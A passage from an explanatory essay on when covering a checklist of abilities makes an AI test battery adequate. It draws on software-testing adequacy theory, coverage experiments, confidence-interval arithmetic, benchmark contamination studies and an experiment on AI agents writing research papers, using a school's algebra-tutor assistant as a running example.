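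Drug researchers have a shortcut for this called the *rule of three*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that when a side effect does not occur in *n* patients, the upper limit on its risk is about 3/*n*. By the same calculation, an evaluator would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. Greater confidence requires more trials. At 99% confidence, 100 trials without a failure only rule out rates above about 4.5%.

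As with the transcript scanners, the limit covers only failures that the test could detect. When researchers report no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly they looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long.

The trials must also be independent. Milletarì and Kundu point out that repeating a task gives more information about that task, but none about tasks the evaluator has not tried. With *M* tasks and *N* attempts at each, they show that the variance (the squared standard error) of the average success rate is

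*v*/*M* + *q*/(*N* × *M*),

where *v* measures how much the true success rate varies between tasks and *q* measures the luck in a single attempt. More attempts shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. Only more tasks can shrink both.

In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the average success rate was 48%. Treating all 400 attempts as independent gave a 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 53%, but the correct calculation gave about 34% to 63%.

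A perfect record can be much weaker evidence when it comes from repeating the same few conversations. Suppose the school has only ten different conversations and runs each of them ten times without a failure. If the assistant behaves the same way each time a conversation is repeated, the school has ten independent observations, not a hundred. The assistant could then fail in up to about 26% of new conversations, even if they are similar to the ten the school tried.

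## Does covering the whole list make a battery adequate?

A single conversation would give the school full coverage, so full coverage alone can't make a battery adequate. Since the 1970s, software engineers have been asking what makes a set of tests adequate, because a program may accept billions of different inputs and a tester has time to try only a few.

Software engineers also use lists to judge whether a set of tests is good enough. Their rule for deciding this is called a *test adequacy criterion*. The textbook chapter *Test Case Selection and Adequacy* (2007) explains that testers usually turn such a rule into a list of "test obligations", and meet the criterion when every obligation is satisfied by at least one test, which amounts to covering the whole list. The list might contain lines of code that the tests must run, whereas an AI evaluator's list contains abilities that the tests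 must check.

### When passing a test proves a program correct

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra claimed in 1972 that testing can be "used to show the presence of bugs, but never their absence". Three years later, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that tests with the right structure can show that a program has no errors. Their proof depends on two properties of a criterion, which Zhu, Hall and May (1997) describe in the survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*:

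- A criterion is **reliable** if every test set that satisfies it gives the same result. The program passes all of these sets or fails all of them.
- A criterion is **valid** if, whenever the program is wrong for some input, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion makes it fail.

A program passes a test set if it gives the correct output for every test in it. (Psychologists use "reliable" and "valid" differently, for scores that are consistent and tests that measure their construct.)

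If a criterion is both valid and reliable, a program that passes one test set satisfying it is correct. If the program had an error, some test set that satisfies the criterion would make it fail, because the criterion is valid. But the criterion is also reliable, so every test set that satisfies it gives the same result. The program would then have failed the set it passed, which is a contradiction.

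A short program shows how each property can be missing. It should take a whole number *d* and return *d* + *d*, but the programmer typed the wrong symbol, so it returns *d* × *d*.

| *d* | Correct answer | Program's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Fail |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | Pass |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | Fail |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | Fail |

The two formulas agree only at 0 and 2, so the program is wrong for every other number. A tester might use three criteria for it.

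| Criterion | Reliable for this program? | Valid for this program? |
|---|---|---|
| Test 0, 2 or both, and nothing else | Yes, every allowed set passes | No, no allowed set exposes the error |
| Test any one number | No, 2 passes and 3 fails | Yes, 3 exposes the error |
| Include at least one number above 2 | Yes, every allowed set fails | Yes, every allowed set exposes the error |

A tester who uses only 0 and 2 will always be falsely reassured, while one who picks any number might find the error or might pick 2 and miss it.

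The program also shows that a test with full coverage can miss an error. It has a single instruction, so any test runs 100% of its code and follows its only path. A tester who tries *d* = 2 gets complete coverage and a perfect score, even though the program cannot add. Goodenough and Gerhart use their own examples to show why running every statement, decision or path in a program is not usually enough to make a test reliable.

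The criterion "Cover all six items" has this weakness too. Suppose that every student in one set of conversations drops a minus sign, and every student in another mishandles a fraction. Both sets cover "finds where the mistake lies", but an assistant might pass the first set and fail the second. Many AI systems also vary their answers at random, so the assistant might pass a set one day and fail the same set the next. The criterion would then be unreliable even if it allowed only one set.

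### Why no general method exists

Testing at least one number above 2 works perfectly for this program, but only someone who knows the error can see that. Suppose the program instead returned *d* + *d* up to 1,000 and zero for anything larger. It would pass a test set containing only 3 and fail one containing 1,001, so the criterion would no longer be reliable. Whether a criterion has the two properties depends on what is wrong with the program, which is what the tester is trying to find out.

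Weyuker and Ostrand (1980) examined the theory in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*. They pointed out, as Zhu, Hall and May report, that for any given program every criterion is either reliable or valid. If a criterion is not valid, the program has an error but passes every test set the criterion allows, which makes the criterion reliable. This is why the table includes "test only 0 and 2". Reliability alone doesn't make a criterion good, since a criterion that never catches an error is also reliable.

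If the program is correct, every criterion is reliable and valid, because the program passes every test and has no error to expose. To confirm that a weak criterion has these properties for a particular program, a tester would therefore have to establish most of what the tests were supposed to show.

Zhu, Hall and May cite a 1976 result by William Howden that no *computable* criterion guarantees both properties for all programs. A criterion is computable if a computer can apply it by following fixed steps that always end. If such a criterion could choose a suitable finite test set for any program, running those tests would settle whether that program was correct, and computer scientists already knew that no general method can do this. After Howden's result, researchers mostly gave up on ideal criteria and looked for useful approximations.

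The theorem also assumes that each test is judged correctly. Software engineers call the judge a *test oracle*, which may be a person, an answer key or a language model. In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) call an oracle *complete* if it accepts every correct result and *sound* if every result it accepts is correct. An oracle that accepts only 1⅓ is incomplete if 1.3334 is also accurate enough. Rejecting 1.3334 is then a false failure, like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

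An unsound oracle, meaning one that accepts wrong results, does more damage to the argument for adequacy, because no choice of tests can make up for it. Staats and colleagues observe that oracles are rarely sound in practice, often because they check only some of a program's outputs. τ-bench's marking, for example, passed an agent that had done nothing.

### Tested parts and untested combinations

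In *Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy*, Weyuker (1986) wrote down conditions, or axioms, that any sensible criterion should meet. She checked five existing criteria and found that only two met them all.

Some of the axioms are obvious, such as that an empty test set is never adequate and that adding tests to an adequate set cannot make it inadequate. The second axiom has a less obvious consequence, which is that a test set's adequacy cannot depend on the program passing it. If it did, a tester could take an adequate set that the program passes, add a test that exposes an error, and so make the set inadequate, even though it had become more informative. One of the criteria Weyuker examined originally included such a requirement, and she recommended dropping it. Likewise, the adequacy of an AI battery does not depend on whether any system passes it.

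Under the axioms that matter most for checklists, adequately testing a program's components does not guarantee that the whole program has been adequately tested, or vice versa.

An AI agent that arranges meetings might pass one test of reading times from a calendar and another of converting times between London and Tokyo. When someone asks it to schedule a call with Tokyo, it might still read a time that the calendar has already converted and convert it again. The agent has both abilities, and its error is in how it combines them. Conversely, an agent might arrange a hundred meetings within London without a mistake, which would be good evidence that it can arrange local meetings but almost none that it can handle time zones.

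An evaluator who tests each item separately can cover a whole list without testing any combination of items. A list of *n* items contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. Ten items make 1,013 combinations of two or more, including 45 pairs and 120 triples. The 47 narrow abilities in the AGI definition make 1,081 pairs and 16,215 triples.

A ten-item battery can test pairs of abilities without adding 45 more tests, because a task that draws on five abilities covers ten pairs and ten triples at once. When a system fails such a task, however, the evaluator cannot easily tell which ability or combination was responsible, so it helps to keep the separate tests as well. Many combinations also don't matter. Few jobs require calculus and a sense of rhythm at once, but arranging a week of meals around an allergy that someone mentioned last month requires both planning and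 long-term memory.

The school is in a better position than most, because its grader marks all six items on each reply. The school can count the replies that satisfy all six to learn whether the assistant can point to a mistake without giving away the answer. It would lose this information if it tested each item in a separate set of conversations.

### Experiments on code coverage

According to the theory, covering the whole list can't guarantee that a battery is adequate, but it could still be a good sign in practice. Software engineers can check this by measuring how many errors different test sets catch.

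In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) studied five large Java systems, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. The systems' developers had already written between 628 and 7,947 tests for each one. For each system, Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 1,000 random collections, or suites, of three tests, then 1,000 each of 10, 30, 100 and so on, as far as the number of available tests allowed. They measured how much of the code each of the resulting 31,000 suites ran and what share of many small planted faults it detected.

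Suites with higher coverage generally detected more faults, but this might be due to their size, since larger suites run more code and have more chances to catch a fault. Among suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and the share of faults detected was low to moderate.

Inozemtseva and Holmes also tried stricter kinds of coverage. The simplest kind measures only whether the tests run each statement. The strictest measures whether they try every combination of conditions in each decision, so an instruction to act "if the account is open and in credit" requires four tests. The stricter kinds gave no more insight into how well a suite detected faults. The researchers concluded that coverage is useful for finding parts of a program that need more testing, but that developers should not use it as a quality target.

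Holmes later co-wrote a reply disputing how studies like this one handle size. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue that size is not a confounding variable (an outside factor that makes two things look related when they aren't) and that researchers should not artificially hold size constant. They call it unrealistic to sort randomly drawn suites by size, and cite earlier evidence that large suites with low coverage and small suites with high coverage hardly ever occur in practice.

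To illustrate this objection, suppose a developer notices that no test runs the refund code, so she writes one. Her suite grew because she wanted more coverage, so comparing it only with others of the same size removes some of the benefit of pursuing coverage.

Comparing only suites of the same size can also hide a real effect of coverage. Suppose suites of ten tests all cover between 28% and 32% of a program, and suites of a hundred all cover between 68% and 72%. Within either size, coverage varies so little that chance differences between suites will obscure its effect, even if going from 30% to 70% makes a large difference.

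Chen and colleagues also studied 231 real faults from open-source programs. For each fault, they built 100 test sets by picking tests at random and keeping those that ran new code. As a set's coverage rose, it became more likely to detect the fault, but it also grew larger. The researchers point out that this pattern therefore cannot show whether tests chosen for coverage are better than the same number chosen at random.

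The two ways of handling size suit different decisions. An evaluator deciding whether to spread a fixed 500 test questions across more checklist items needs to compare batteries of equal size. A buyer choosing between two finished batteries, who wants the one more likely to expose problems, can reasonably prefer the one with higher coverage, even if it is better partly because it is longer.

Neither study provides much evidence about reaching 100% coverage. The complete suites that Inozemtseva and Holmes sampled from ran between 27% and 91% of their systems' statements, so the experiment compared only levels of partial coverage. Some of the older studies they review, on much smaller programs, found that fault detection improved mainly at high levels of coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes also excluded any planted fault that a system's full suite missed, assuming it didn't change the program's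 behavior. For one system this removed 35% of the planted faults, and some of them may have been real errors that no existing test could catch. Language models also fail in different ways from Java programs, so we can't assume these correlations hold for AI batteries.

Pezzè and Young (2007) suggest treating adequacy criteria like design rules in building, such as a minimum slope for a roof so that it sheds snow. A roof that breaks the rule has a known problem, but one that follows it may still leak. Similarly, a battery with no question on fractions is inadequate for judging an algebra tutor, but adding one may not make it adequate.

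### Instructions that a benchmark never exercises

Evaluators of AI have started to borrow these methods. One recent example concerns *agent skills*, files of written instructions that tell an AI agent how to do a type of job, such as editing spreadsheets. Some of these files have more than 100,000 downloads. An agent may complete a benchmark task while using only a small part of a file, and someone who sees it succeed could easily assume that it follows the rest of the file too.

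In *Skill Coverage*, Tan, Huang and Sun (2026) measured how much of each file the benchmark tasks exercise. A language model first reads the file and proposes a list of constraints, each in the form "When this condition holds, the agent shall do that." People then check the list, removing background information, merging duplicates and splitting any constraint that contains several requirements. A language model then compares each constraint with the record of what the agent did and chooses one of three labels. The example in the table is an instruction that agents should use Excel formulas when they add calculated values to a spreadsheet.

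| Label | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Not covered | It never added a calculated value |
| Pass | It added the values with Excel formulas |
| Fail | It calculated the values in Python and pasted them in |

A constraint counts as covered whether the agent passes or fails. The agent gets no credit for just saying it used formulas. The label must be based on evidence such as the finished file or the commands the agent ran.

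Tan and colleagues applied this to SkillsBench, a benchmark that tests whether skills help agents complete tasks. Across five pairings of an agent with a language model, the runs' average coverage ranged from 38.66% to 45.51% of the constraints, so more than half went untested.

The language model's labels contain some errors. On a sample that people also labelled, its labels matched theirs 88.58% of the time on whether a run covered a constraint, and 81.89% on which of the three labels to give. But even if every mismatch on coverage were a covered constraint that the model missed, the averages would rise by only about 11 points, to between 50% and 57%, which would still leave a large share of the instructions untested.

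A benchmark can show that skills help with certain tasks without testing every line of them, so leaving lines untested is not necessarily a fault in SkillsBench. But its results are not evidence about the untested lines. If a skill has 20 instructions and a task tests eight, a result showing that an agent followed all eight may easily lead a reader to conclude that it follows the whole skill.

The study also suggests that an evaluator cannot always confirm full coverage before a system takes the test. The school can do so because it decides what students say in its conversations. But some conditions depend on the agent's own choices. For example, the instruction about formulas never applies to an agent that adds no calculated values to a spreadsheet, though it may apply to another agent given the same task. The same benchmark can therefore test two agents on different constraints, so an evaluator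 who compares their pass rates should check that they covered the same ones.

Recording failures separately can show researchers which instructions to emphasise, which a single "failed" for the whole task would not. In tasks that agents had failed, Tan and colleagues found the instructions that the agent had reached but not followed, and rewrote the skill to emphasise them. Over three further attempts, agents completed an average of 16.0% of these tasks, though they might have completed some of them without the added emphasis, just by trying again.

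### Gaps inside a covered item

A battery can nominally cover an item and still miss most of what people mean by its name. For example, a poetry benchmark may contain no haikus. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) describes a search tool for finding such gaps. The user describes an ability in ordinary words. A language model writes a few sample questions that would test it, and the tool searches more than 20 collections of benchmarks for similar questions. A language model then removes clearly irrelevant results.

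Diddee and colleagues found far fewer relevant benchmark questions when they searched for programming in Go instead of Python. A battery drawn from these benchmarks could cover "programming" with hundreds of questions and still give a company that writes its software in Go very little information. The researchers also looked at Hindu Knowledge, a question set that tests the hierarchy of deities but not the origins of sacred texts.

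Models that ranked near the top on the multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could fall almost to the bottom on questions from another benchmark, which also cover Hinduism but ask models to complete a passage. In Goodenough and Gerhart's terms, "include questions about Hinduism" is not a reliable criterion, because a model's result depends on which of the permitted questions the evaluator chooses. The difference might come from the subject matter or from the format.

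The tool is better at finding relevant questions than at showing that none exist. An automatic grader judged about 89% of its top 20 results at least partly relevant for academic topics and 84% for broad skills, but only 56% for specific applications such as studying for an exam. In a test on academic topics, the top 20 results contained about 42% of the questions the researchers had marked as relevant. This understates the tool's performance somewhat, because questions from a closely related topic counted as misses. Still, if a search for haikus finds none, it is worth looking further, because the benchmarks may contain some that the tool missed.

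Dividing items more finely would catch some of these gaps. "Programming" could become "programming in Python" and "programming in Go". But the Go questions might still leave out programs that do several things at once, or programs that other people wrote badly. At some point the evaluator has to stop dividing and assume that the remaining differences don't matter much.

### Finite tests and general ability

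This difficulty is greatest when the list is supposed to cover general ability. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares general benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* storybook that is billed as showing everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms include the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall. When the character Grover thinks he has seen it all, he finds a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

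Raji and colleagues' two main examples are ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a group of language tests. Many researchers treated high scores on these as progress towards general vision or general language understanding. Raji and colleagues argue that no benchmark can support such claims, because any benchmark is finite, specific and tied to a context.

Part of their criticism is about how people choose tasks. They expect a real test of general ability to select its tasks systematically or from a theory of the abilities involved, but they find that builders mostly used whatever was easy to obtain. The AGI definition does considerably better here, since its ten domains come from CHC theory, but the criticism that a battery is finite still applies to it.

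A battery's finite size can't be the whole problem, though. A polling company can learn a great deal about 50 million voters by asking 1,000 of them, because the voters are a definite group from which it can draw people at random. The school could do something similar if it had records of 50,000 real homework conversations. A random hundred would represent the rest fairly well, within sampling error.

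General ability has no defined set of tasks to sample from. Nobody can list every task that calls for reasoning, or decide how often each one should appear in a sample, so an evaluator who picks 1,000 reasoning questions can't work out how far the result might be from the "true" score on all reasoning tasks. More questions would make the score more precise, but only for the kinds of question the evaluator thought to include.

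This version of the argument is narrower than the museum comparison suggests, and harder to answer. It does not count against ordinary benchmarks when the claim is about a definite use. Raji and colleagues themselves accept benchmarks for practical tasks such as speech recognition, where people can compare the test with what the system will have to do. A battery can be adequate for the claim that a model transcribes calls to a particular bank, but it is much harder to see how any battery could be adequate for the claim that a model understands language. Adding an item called "other" would not help, because the evaluator would still have to decide what to put in it.

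### When coverage is enough

Coverage suffices when the possible inputs are few enough to test them all. Suppose a bank's system reads five yes-or-no answers on a form and decides whether to send the application to a person. There are only 2⁵, or 32, possible sets of answers. If the system always treats the same answers the same way, and a sound oracle accepts all 32 decisions, the system is correct.

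Very few AI systems have such a small set of inputs. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10³⁰ ten-word messages. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. Weyuker accepted that testing every input is adequate, but one of her axioms is that a useful criterion must not always require it.

The other case is when the inputs can be divided into what Weyuker and Ostrand call "revealing subdomains", groups in which the program fails on every input if it fails on any. One test per group is then enough. For the program that returns *d* × *d*, the numbers above 2 form such a group because it gets all of them wrong, but the even numbers do not, because it gets 2 right and 4 wrong.

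How much a checklist helps depends on whether its categories match the kinds of case in which systems fail. Suppose students make ten kinds of algebra mistake equally often, and an assistant always misses one kind but always finds the other nine. A battery with one conversation for each kind is certain to expose the problem, while ten conversations chosen at random would miss it about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If the assistant instead misses one mistake in ten of *every* kind, a battery with one conversation per kind would also find nothing about 35% of the time, so it would be no better than random selection.

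An evaluator can test whether a group is uniform by trying several cases from it. If the assistant finds some dropped minus signs and misses others, the cases in that group don't all succeed or fail together, so one conversation is not enough to cover it. If the assistant finds every one tried, the group may be uniform, or the evaluator may not have tried the difficult cases.

Bernot (1992), in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, treats such assumptions as an explicit part of testing. He calls them hypotheses, and they express the gap between passing a test and being correct. The number of tests needed depends on how strong the hypotheses are.

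The doubling program shows how this works and how it can go wrong. Suppose the tester knows that the program calculates a formula of the form *ad*² + *bd* + *c*. Two different formulas of this kind can agree on at most two values of *d*, so correct answers on three different values prove that the program is right. Tests on 0, 2 and any other number would be enough, and the faulty program would fail the third test. If the tester instead assumes that the formula has no *d*² term, two correct answers are enough. But the faulty program calculates *d* × *d*, so a tester who made this assumption could try 0 and 2, see both pass, and conclude that the program was correct.

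Tests for people often depend on hypotheses like these. A driving examiner who sees a learner stop at a few red lights assumes that the learner will stop at others. This is reasonable because examiners have long experience of how people drive, and someone who stops at a red light in the rain almost never drives through one in the sun. An evaluator who gives an AI system an equally short test needs separate evidence that the system's success in one situation predicts success in similar ones. Few human examiners would have thought to check for a failure like GPT-3's trouble with an extra blank space.

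## What evidence beyond the list can support a claim of adequacy

Once an evaluator publishes a checklist, developers can train their models to pass it. A vendor that has read the school's six items might write thousands of practice conversations in the same format and train its assistant on them until it passes. The assistant may then be a better tutor, or may only be better at conversations that look like the school's.

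Training towards a list can be harmless. Driving instructors teach parallel parking partly because examiners test it, and their students do learn to park. Training becomes a problem when it raises the score by more than it raises the ability, because a pass is then weaker evidence about untested cases.

Suppose half of all assistants are good tutors, and 95% of the good ones and 5% of the poor ones pass the school's battery. Then 95% of the assistants that pass are good. If practice on similar conversations lets 60% of the poor ones pass, only about 61% of the assistants that pass are good, even though the list and the pass marks have not changed.

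### Leaked questions and lucky versions

The simplest way for a score to outrun ability is *contamination*, which means that test questions were in the model's training data. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the questions and would get a share *t* of new ones right, its score is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *t*.

An assistant that handles only 70% of new conversations well can reach the school's pass mark of 90% if it has memorised good replies to two-thirds of the test.

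*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports direct evidence of contamination in 20 benchmarks. Some base models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. When the researchers gave no credit for the leaked questions, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. A product built on a public base model may inherit this contamination even if the product's developer never used the test.

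Giving no credit for leaked questions is a severe correction, since a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. Suppose 30 of 100 questions leaked, and a model correctly answers all of those and 49 of the other 70. Its raw score is 79%, which falls to 49% with no credit for the leaked questions. Excluding those questions from the test gives 70%, which is probably the best of the three estimates unless the leaked questions were unusually hard or easy.

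A score can also be too high even if no question has leaked. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes *adaptive overfitting*, in which developers repeatedly test a model and use the results to decide what to change. Suppose a developer makes 20 versions of an assistant, each of which would get 80% of all possible questions right, and keeps the one that does best on a 100-question test. If luck affects each version separately, the winner will score about 87% on average. On a new test it would average 80%, because the extra seven points came from luck.

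### Score drops on changed questions

If a model has memorised the wording of a question, changing the wording should lower its score. Reddy (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and gave them to six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.0 percentage points, and by 19.8 points in law and ethics.

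Reddy also searched for published copies of 513 MMLU questions and classed 13.8% as contaminated. The figure for philosophy was 66.7%, but 513 questions across 57 subjects averages about nine per subject, so that may be only six questions. The models are older than those now in use. Rewording can also make a question harder to understand, so some of the seven points may reflect difficulty rather than memory.

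Another method is to hide one of the answer options and ask the model to supply it. A model that has memorised the question may be able to do this when understanding the subject alone would not be enough. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed hidden options much less often on newly generated problems than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new ones, and the researchers suspect that the models inferred these from patterns in the other options. A correct guess therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the model had seen the question before.

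*EsoLang-Bench* (2026) describes two earlier results. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues compared scores on GSM8K, the arithmetic test that can earn full marks in the AGI definition, with scores on GSM1k, a fresh set of similar problems. Some models did up to 8% worse on the fresh set. In the same year, Gupta and colleagues found that changing the order of the answer choices could lower accuracy on MMLU by up to 13%.

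These are the largest drops, and many models may have lost much less. The effect of contamination can also depend on how a model answers. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026), a study of tax-law questions, estimated contamination at about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and 30% for GPT-4.1. When the models answered directly, Gemini got 94.85% right and GPT-4.1 got 85.66%. When they translated each case into a logic program for a computer to run, contamination was only weakly related to performance. Gemini 3 Pro is also newer and might have done better without any contamination, so the nine-point gap doesn't measure how much contamination added.

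### Benchmarks that build in their assumptions

Testing a model on new questions can show that it memorised the old ones, but not that everyone has misunderstood the ability being tested. Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that every benchmark contains a theory of the ability it tests. If nobody examines that theory, researchers build systems that do well by its standards, and their success then makes the theory look right.

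Kalaitzidis calls this *circularity* and distinguishes it from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Under Goodhart's law, the real target is assumed to stay the same while the measure becomes a worse guide to it. In his account of circularity, people's idea of the target changes too.

This could happen with tutors. Suppose an early benchmark uses withholding the answer as the main sign of good tutoring. Vendors train for it, schools come to see the top-scoring assistants as models of good teaching, and the next benchmark's builders base their items on what those assistants do, all without anyone checking whether students learn more.

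Kalaitzidis proposes a four-step audit. The auditor states the claimed ability, identifies the theories behind the claim, works out what those theories require of a system, and asks whether a system could get the same test score without meeting those requirements.

Kalaitzidis tries it on a 2026 proposal by Dupoux, LeCun and Malik for AI that learns autonomously, without people managing its training. They suggest measuring how many attempts a system needs to learn a new task, compared with people, and how many hours of exposure it needs to learn language as well as a child. But they also appeal to cybernetics, a tradition in which learning means correcting errors through continuous feedback from the environment. A system could match people on both measures without any such feedback loop, so Kalaitzidis thinks the tests do not support the claim. He suggests cutting off the feedback during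 a test instead. A system that depends on feedback should then adapt less well, while one that relies on what it learned in training should be mostly unaffected.

The audit suits claims about how a system works but is much too strict for claims about results. A benchmark fails the audit whenever a system without the right mechanism can pass the benchmark. A school that only wants students to learn algebra has no reason to reject an assistant for learning in an unusual way. Kalaitzidis partly accepts this limit, since he says his method needs claims stated in terms of mechanisms.

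He also reports no new measurements. His essay gives a plausible account of how researchers in a field could fool themselves, with one worked example, but it does not show how often this happens. He says he would be proved wrong if ordinary benchmarks predicted behaviour in new conditions at least as well as tests designed by his method, and somebody could run that comparison.

### Unseen questions

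Evaluators usually deal with leaked questions by testing the model on questions it cannot have seen. They can keep some questions private, write new ones after the model's training cutoff, or generate them for each test. If the model does as well on these as on the public questions, memorisation probably explains little of its score.

Comparing scores on public and private questions needs care because the two sets may differ in difficulty. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 private ones. Models got 68.3% of the public questions right and 72.0% of the private ones, and only 7 of 28 models did better on the public set. These scores don't rule out a leak, because the public questions may be harder and a leak could have raised scores on them from an even lower level. *AusClinBench* rightly says that this was not a test of contamination.

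Evaluators can allow for difficulty by including a model whose training data cannot contain either set, such as one trained before the benchmark existed. Suppose that model gets 70% of the old questions right and 66% of the new ones, while the model under test gets 90% and 80%. Harder questions probably account for about four points of the second model's ten-point drop, and memory or some other cause for about six.

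Unseen questions also do not stay unseen for long. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) used a test whose creator had kept the questions, answers and source reports off the public web, but warns that a new benchmark may be partly contaminated within a few months. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that there may be too few questions dated after a model's training cutoff to give a precise score, and that software that looks for overlapping text cannot rule out that the training data contained a paraphrase of them.

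The school could ask its teachers to write 50 new conversations each term, use them once, and compare the results with those from the original hundred. For an assistant that scores around 90%, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to ten points between sets of these sizes. The comparison would therefore catch an assistant that had memorised most of the test but could miss one that had memorised only a little of it.

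However many new conversations the teachers write, they will test the same six items, so they cannot reveal what the list leaves out.

### Retests after a delay or a change

An evaluator can also repeat a test later or in different conditions. A delay shows whether a person's learning lasts, but for a model with fixed parameters it matters mainly in memory tests such as Reynolds's. However, a vendor may switch the product to a newer model or rewrite its hidden instructions without changing the product's name.

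Testing an assistant on the same conversations before and after an update is an efficient way to detect such changes. Suppose its score falls from 92 out of 100 to 84, because ten replies went from good to bad and two went from bad to good. If the update had made no difference, each of these twelve changes would have been equally likely to go either way, and at least ten would have been for the worse only about 2% of the time. The school would have good reason to think the update made the assistant worse.

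Changing the test conditions shows what a success depends on. *Large Language Models* cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which GPT-3.5-Turbo, now an old model, answered questions using several documents. Its performance could drop by more than 20% when they moved the document containing the answer. Someone who had always put that document first would have overestimated how well the model could use a long set of documents.

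The school could vary how long the conversations are, how politely students write, or whether their work is typed or photographed. If it changes one thing at a time, it can tell which change caused a drop in performance, but it may miss problems that arise only under combined conditions, such as when a tired student sends a blurred photograph.

A stable score can still be wrong. An assistant that always points to the last line of a student's work will get nearly the same score every time, and retesting will make that score look more trustworthy than it is.

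### Planted faults

The school can check whether the battery would catch a bad assistant by building some bad assistants and running the battery on them. It might take an assistant it considers good and add a hidden instruction, such as "always say that the mistake is in the last line" or "give the answer if the student asks three times".

The school's battery would miss the second fault, because the assistant writes only one reply in each conversation. The faulty assistant would pass every item, and the school would learn from this that it needs longer conversations.

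Suppose the school makes 20 faulty assistants and 14 of them fail its battery. That is a detection rate of 70%, but with only 20 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The six that passed are probably more useful than the percentage, because each one points to something the battery should test.

The percentage applies only to faults like those the school planted. People tend to plant faults they can imagine, which are also the ones they are most likely to have written tests for. A battery might catch 19 of 20 planted faults and still miss most faults in real products.

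The school also needs to test some assistants, or human tutors, that it knows are good, because a battery that fails everyone would catch every planted fault. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, where they had AI agents write two research papers and told them to get repeated reviews from another AI. The AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and human experts later rejected both papers. The reviewer seems to have been right, but it never saw a good paper, and it might have rejected one of those too.

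### Success on real work

The most direct evidence that a system can do a job is that it has done it. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents can do open-ended AI research by giving them the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not have memorised the findings or looked them up. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble what it was built for.

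For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, extra computing power for experiments, and internet access. An author of the original paper then scored the agent's paper from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, and one said that the agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after trying a few that failed. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

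An evaluator with a checklist of research skills could easily have missed this weakness in deciding what to try and when to start again. An agent with the weakness might still pass every item on such a list if it can search the literature, write code, run experiments and format a paper.

But the study covers only two research questions and five runs. Two were pilot runs with less reasoning, two were the main runs, and one repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and ran into similar problems. Two failures in two independent attempts rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 78%. Before the experiments, the median estimate among twelve of the study's collaborators was a 30% chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance. If that had been the true chance for each paper, both would still have failed about half the time.

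The detailed reviews are stronger evidence than this count, since neither paper was close to acceptance and the reviewers gave similar reasons. However, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They released the reviews and some other materials so that people can check their interpretation.

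Blind review would remove some of these biases but bring other problems. Kirgis and colleagues describe experiments at NeurIPS in which two committees judged the same papers and disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the acceptances.

The school needs the assistant to help students learn to solve algebra problems alone. It could randomly assign students to use the assistant or do homework as usual, then test them all without help. With 60 students in each group and scores that typically vary by about 15 points, it could estimate the difference in average scores to within roughly five points. This would measure this learning more directly than any of the six items, but it would take months and would not show why an assistant had failed.

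### Kane's argument-based validation

All this evidence is easier to use if the evaluator has first written down the claim it is meant to support. The psychometrician Michael Kane developed a method for this, called *argument-based validation*, starting in the early 1990s. In his view, people validate a particular interpretation or use of a test's scores rather than the test itself, so the same test can be valid for one use and not for another.

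The method has two stages. The evaluator first sets out every step from the test results to the decision, including the assumptions that each step needs. Then they look for evidence for those assumptions and for reasons to doubt them, paying most attention to the weakest. Kane's typical steps fit the school's decision well:

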